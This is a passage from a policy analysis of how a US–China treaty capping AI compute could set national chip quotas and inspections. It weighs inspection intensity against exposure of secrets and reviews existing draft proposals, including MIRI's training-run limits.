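The illustration also assumes that inspections do the leading state no harm. Suppose it too treated its exposure under the less revealing form of heavy inspection as a loss of compute. If that loss were 18 units, the largest quota it would allow would fall from 33 to 24, and 24 would be the only quota both states accepted. The assumption matters most if inspectors check workloads.

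### Larger quotas or unequal inspections

A treaty could give the more exposed state a larger quota, but a quota only permits a state to own chips and doesn't supply them. China is short of chips, so it might be unable to fill a larger quota unless the United States or its allies sold it more. And if the treaty collapsed after a year, the extra quota would be worthless, while the American government would still know everything its inspectors had learned.

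The states could also keep the quotas as they are and inspect the less exposed state more closely. For chip counts, that is probably the United States, which could go beyond the selective voluntary offers that nuclear powers made under the NPT. In the illustration, suppose the trailing state gets medium inspection, while the leading state opens up enough to reduce doubt about its own compliance from 8 units to 2. The trailing state's minimum quota drops only from 22.5 to 21, because it needs just one extra unit of quota for every four units its rival might be hiding. The change is worthwhile only if the leading state puts the harm from its own extra exposure at less than 3 units.

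The reverse arrangement would be much more reassuring to the leading state, which worries most about hidden Chinese capacity. But the arrangement would put the heaviest inspections on China, which has more to lose from them and whose officials already complain about one-way transparency.

### A yearly number of challenge inspections

The parties could also limit how often inspectors may demand to see an undeclared site. States have agreed to yearly inspection numbers before, with New START allowing 18 a year and the original START treaty 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported New START, argued that the two totals were equivalent because ten of the 18 inspections each covered what had previously taken two. Inspectors also had 35 sites to cover, down from 70. How closely inspectors can examine a state therefore depends on what each visit includes as well as the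 number of visits.

Suppose a state has hidden chips in five of 50 suspicious buildings, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one hidden site, and seven would have a 55% chance. Good intelligence would improve those odds. Capping the number of inspections makes it harder for a rival to use them to tour military bases. But the number can become a test of political will, as it did in 1963.

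### Quotas that rise as inspections prove themselves

States have disagreed about whether disarmament or inspection should come first since the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its control over nuclear weapons in stages, once an international inspection system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed to ban the weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. *Arms Inspection*, a 1962 study, summarized the Soviet position as "no more control than there is disarmament" and the American position as "no more disarmament than there is control".

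Under a plan by the lawyer Louis Sohn, described in Daedalus, inspectors would at first search only an unpredictably chosen fraction of each country, and the fraction would grow as the countries disarmed. Wiesner added that countries could put surplus weapons in supervised depots and take them back if the later stages failed. He thought states would be less particular about the balance at each step if they knew it was temporary.

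A compute treaty could raise the trailing state's quota in stages. In the illustration, the two states could begin with medium inspection and a quota of 25, then move to 30 once better devices made heavy inspection less revealing. Meanwhile, China could store its surplus chips in a sealed warehouse that both sides watched, though it could seize them quickly if it wanted to break out of the treaty.

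But someone has to decide that the inspections have worked. That decision would reduce the leading state's advantage from 2.8:1 to 2.3:1, so the leading state would have a reason to keep finding fault with the inspections. The trailing state might then conclude, as Saddam did, that the promised reward would never come. An automatic increase after, say, three years without a violation would be harder to block, but it would also benefit a trailing state that planned to comply only until it had the larger quota.

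### Who inspects, and what they may keep

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre in Sweden, has scored 31 arms control agreements by how intensive their verification is. The score is based on the number of inspection mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, whether they work for the parties or for a third party, and whether visits are automatic or happen on request. Negotiators can adjust these features separately, so a treaty could give inspectors extensive access but require them to work for a third party instead of the rival state.

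In the illustration, third-party inspectors would lower *e* if they kept what they saw secret, but would raise *h* if the rival doubted them. Because the CIA used the inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence, Beijing might not expect *e* to fall by much.

Daley imagines an agreement in which a secretariat run by both countries would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with lists of chips. It would ask for access to a site only if the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

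Such limits might work as well as the INF Treaty's scanner did. But Daley's warning that better monitoring can also mean better spying applies here. Suppose new analytical tools reduced *h* under medium inspection from 8 to 6, but let a rival infer so much more that *e* doubled from 3 to 6. The range of acceptable quotas would shrink from 4.5 units to 4, even though the inspectors had become more accurate. Progress in verification lowers *e* in the last row of the table, but it may not always do so.

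### What existing proposals do about national shares

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a stricter limit of 10²³.

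These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about four times the prohibited amount of compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about five times the prohibited amount for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. By the draft's measure of an H100, 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only a week to reach 10²². At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips would later allow fewer inspections.

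The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms. The draft uses an estimate that such algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, without the restriction, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

The draft's summary, statement of purpose and definitions contain no national shares of compute, and the thresholds are the same for every country. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, whatever their shares of the world's chips. Uniform thresholds avoid an argument over whether the ratio should be 3:1 or 4:1. But, like any cap on training runs, they would leave the United States free to use its much larger stock of chips for other things, which would matter to a government that cared about economic or military advantage.

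Scher and colleagues are less concerned with relative advantage than with the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because they think one secret project could be enough to cause a catastrophe. This puts their treaty near the zero end of Wiesner's curve, where inspection has to be closest. They accept that the treaty could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead, but they consider racing worse. If both governments agreed with them about the risk of extinction, *e* would hardly matter. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt development, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement.

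*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes even closer inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Inspectors could then enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves, without waiting for new verification technology. The commentary proposes no national quotas.

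| Proposal | What it limits | Inspection | National shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Size of training runs, and some research | Continuous access to all but small groups of chips | None in the summary, purpose or definitions |
| AI Frontiers | Development at leading companies | Inspectors inside the companies, with access to their records | None |
| Daley | Nothing, if large runs are declared and monitored | Narrow records, with site visits if there is evidence of a violation | None |

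In the illustration's terms, AI Frontiers proposes the heaviest inspection and argues that *e* is small anyway, because inspectors would learn little that a determined rival couldn't already steal. Employees change jobs, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies and hackers can get much of the rest.

This argument is partly right but seems too strong. If secrets spread that easily, the best American models would probably not still be ahead of the Chinese ones. A spy who steals part of a company's code also learns less, and more slowly, than an inspector who is allowed to read all of it. And the argument is about research secrets, which are mainly an American worry. It does much less to reassure a Chinese official who fears that inspectors will find out where the chips came from or which ones the army uses.
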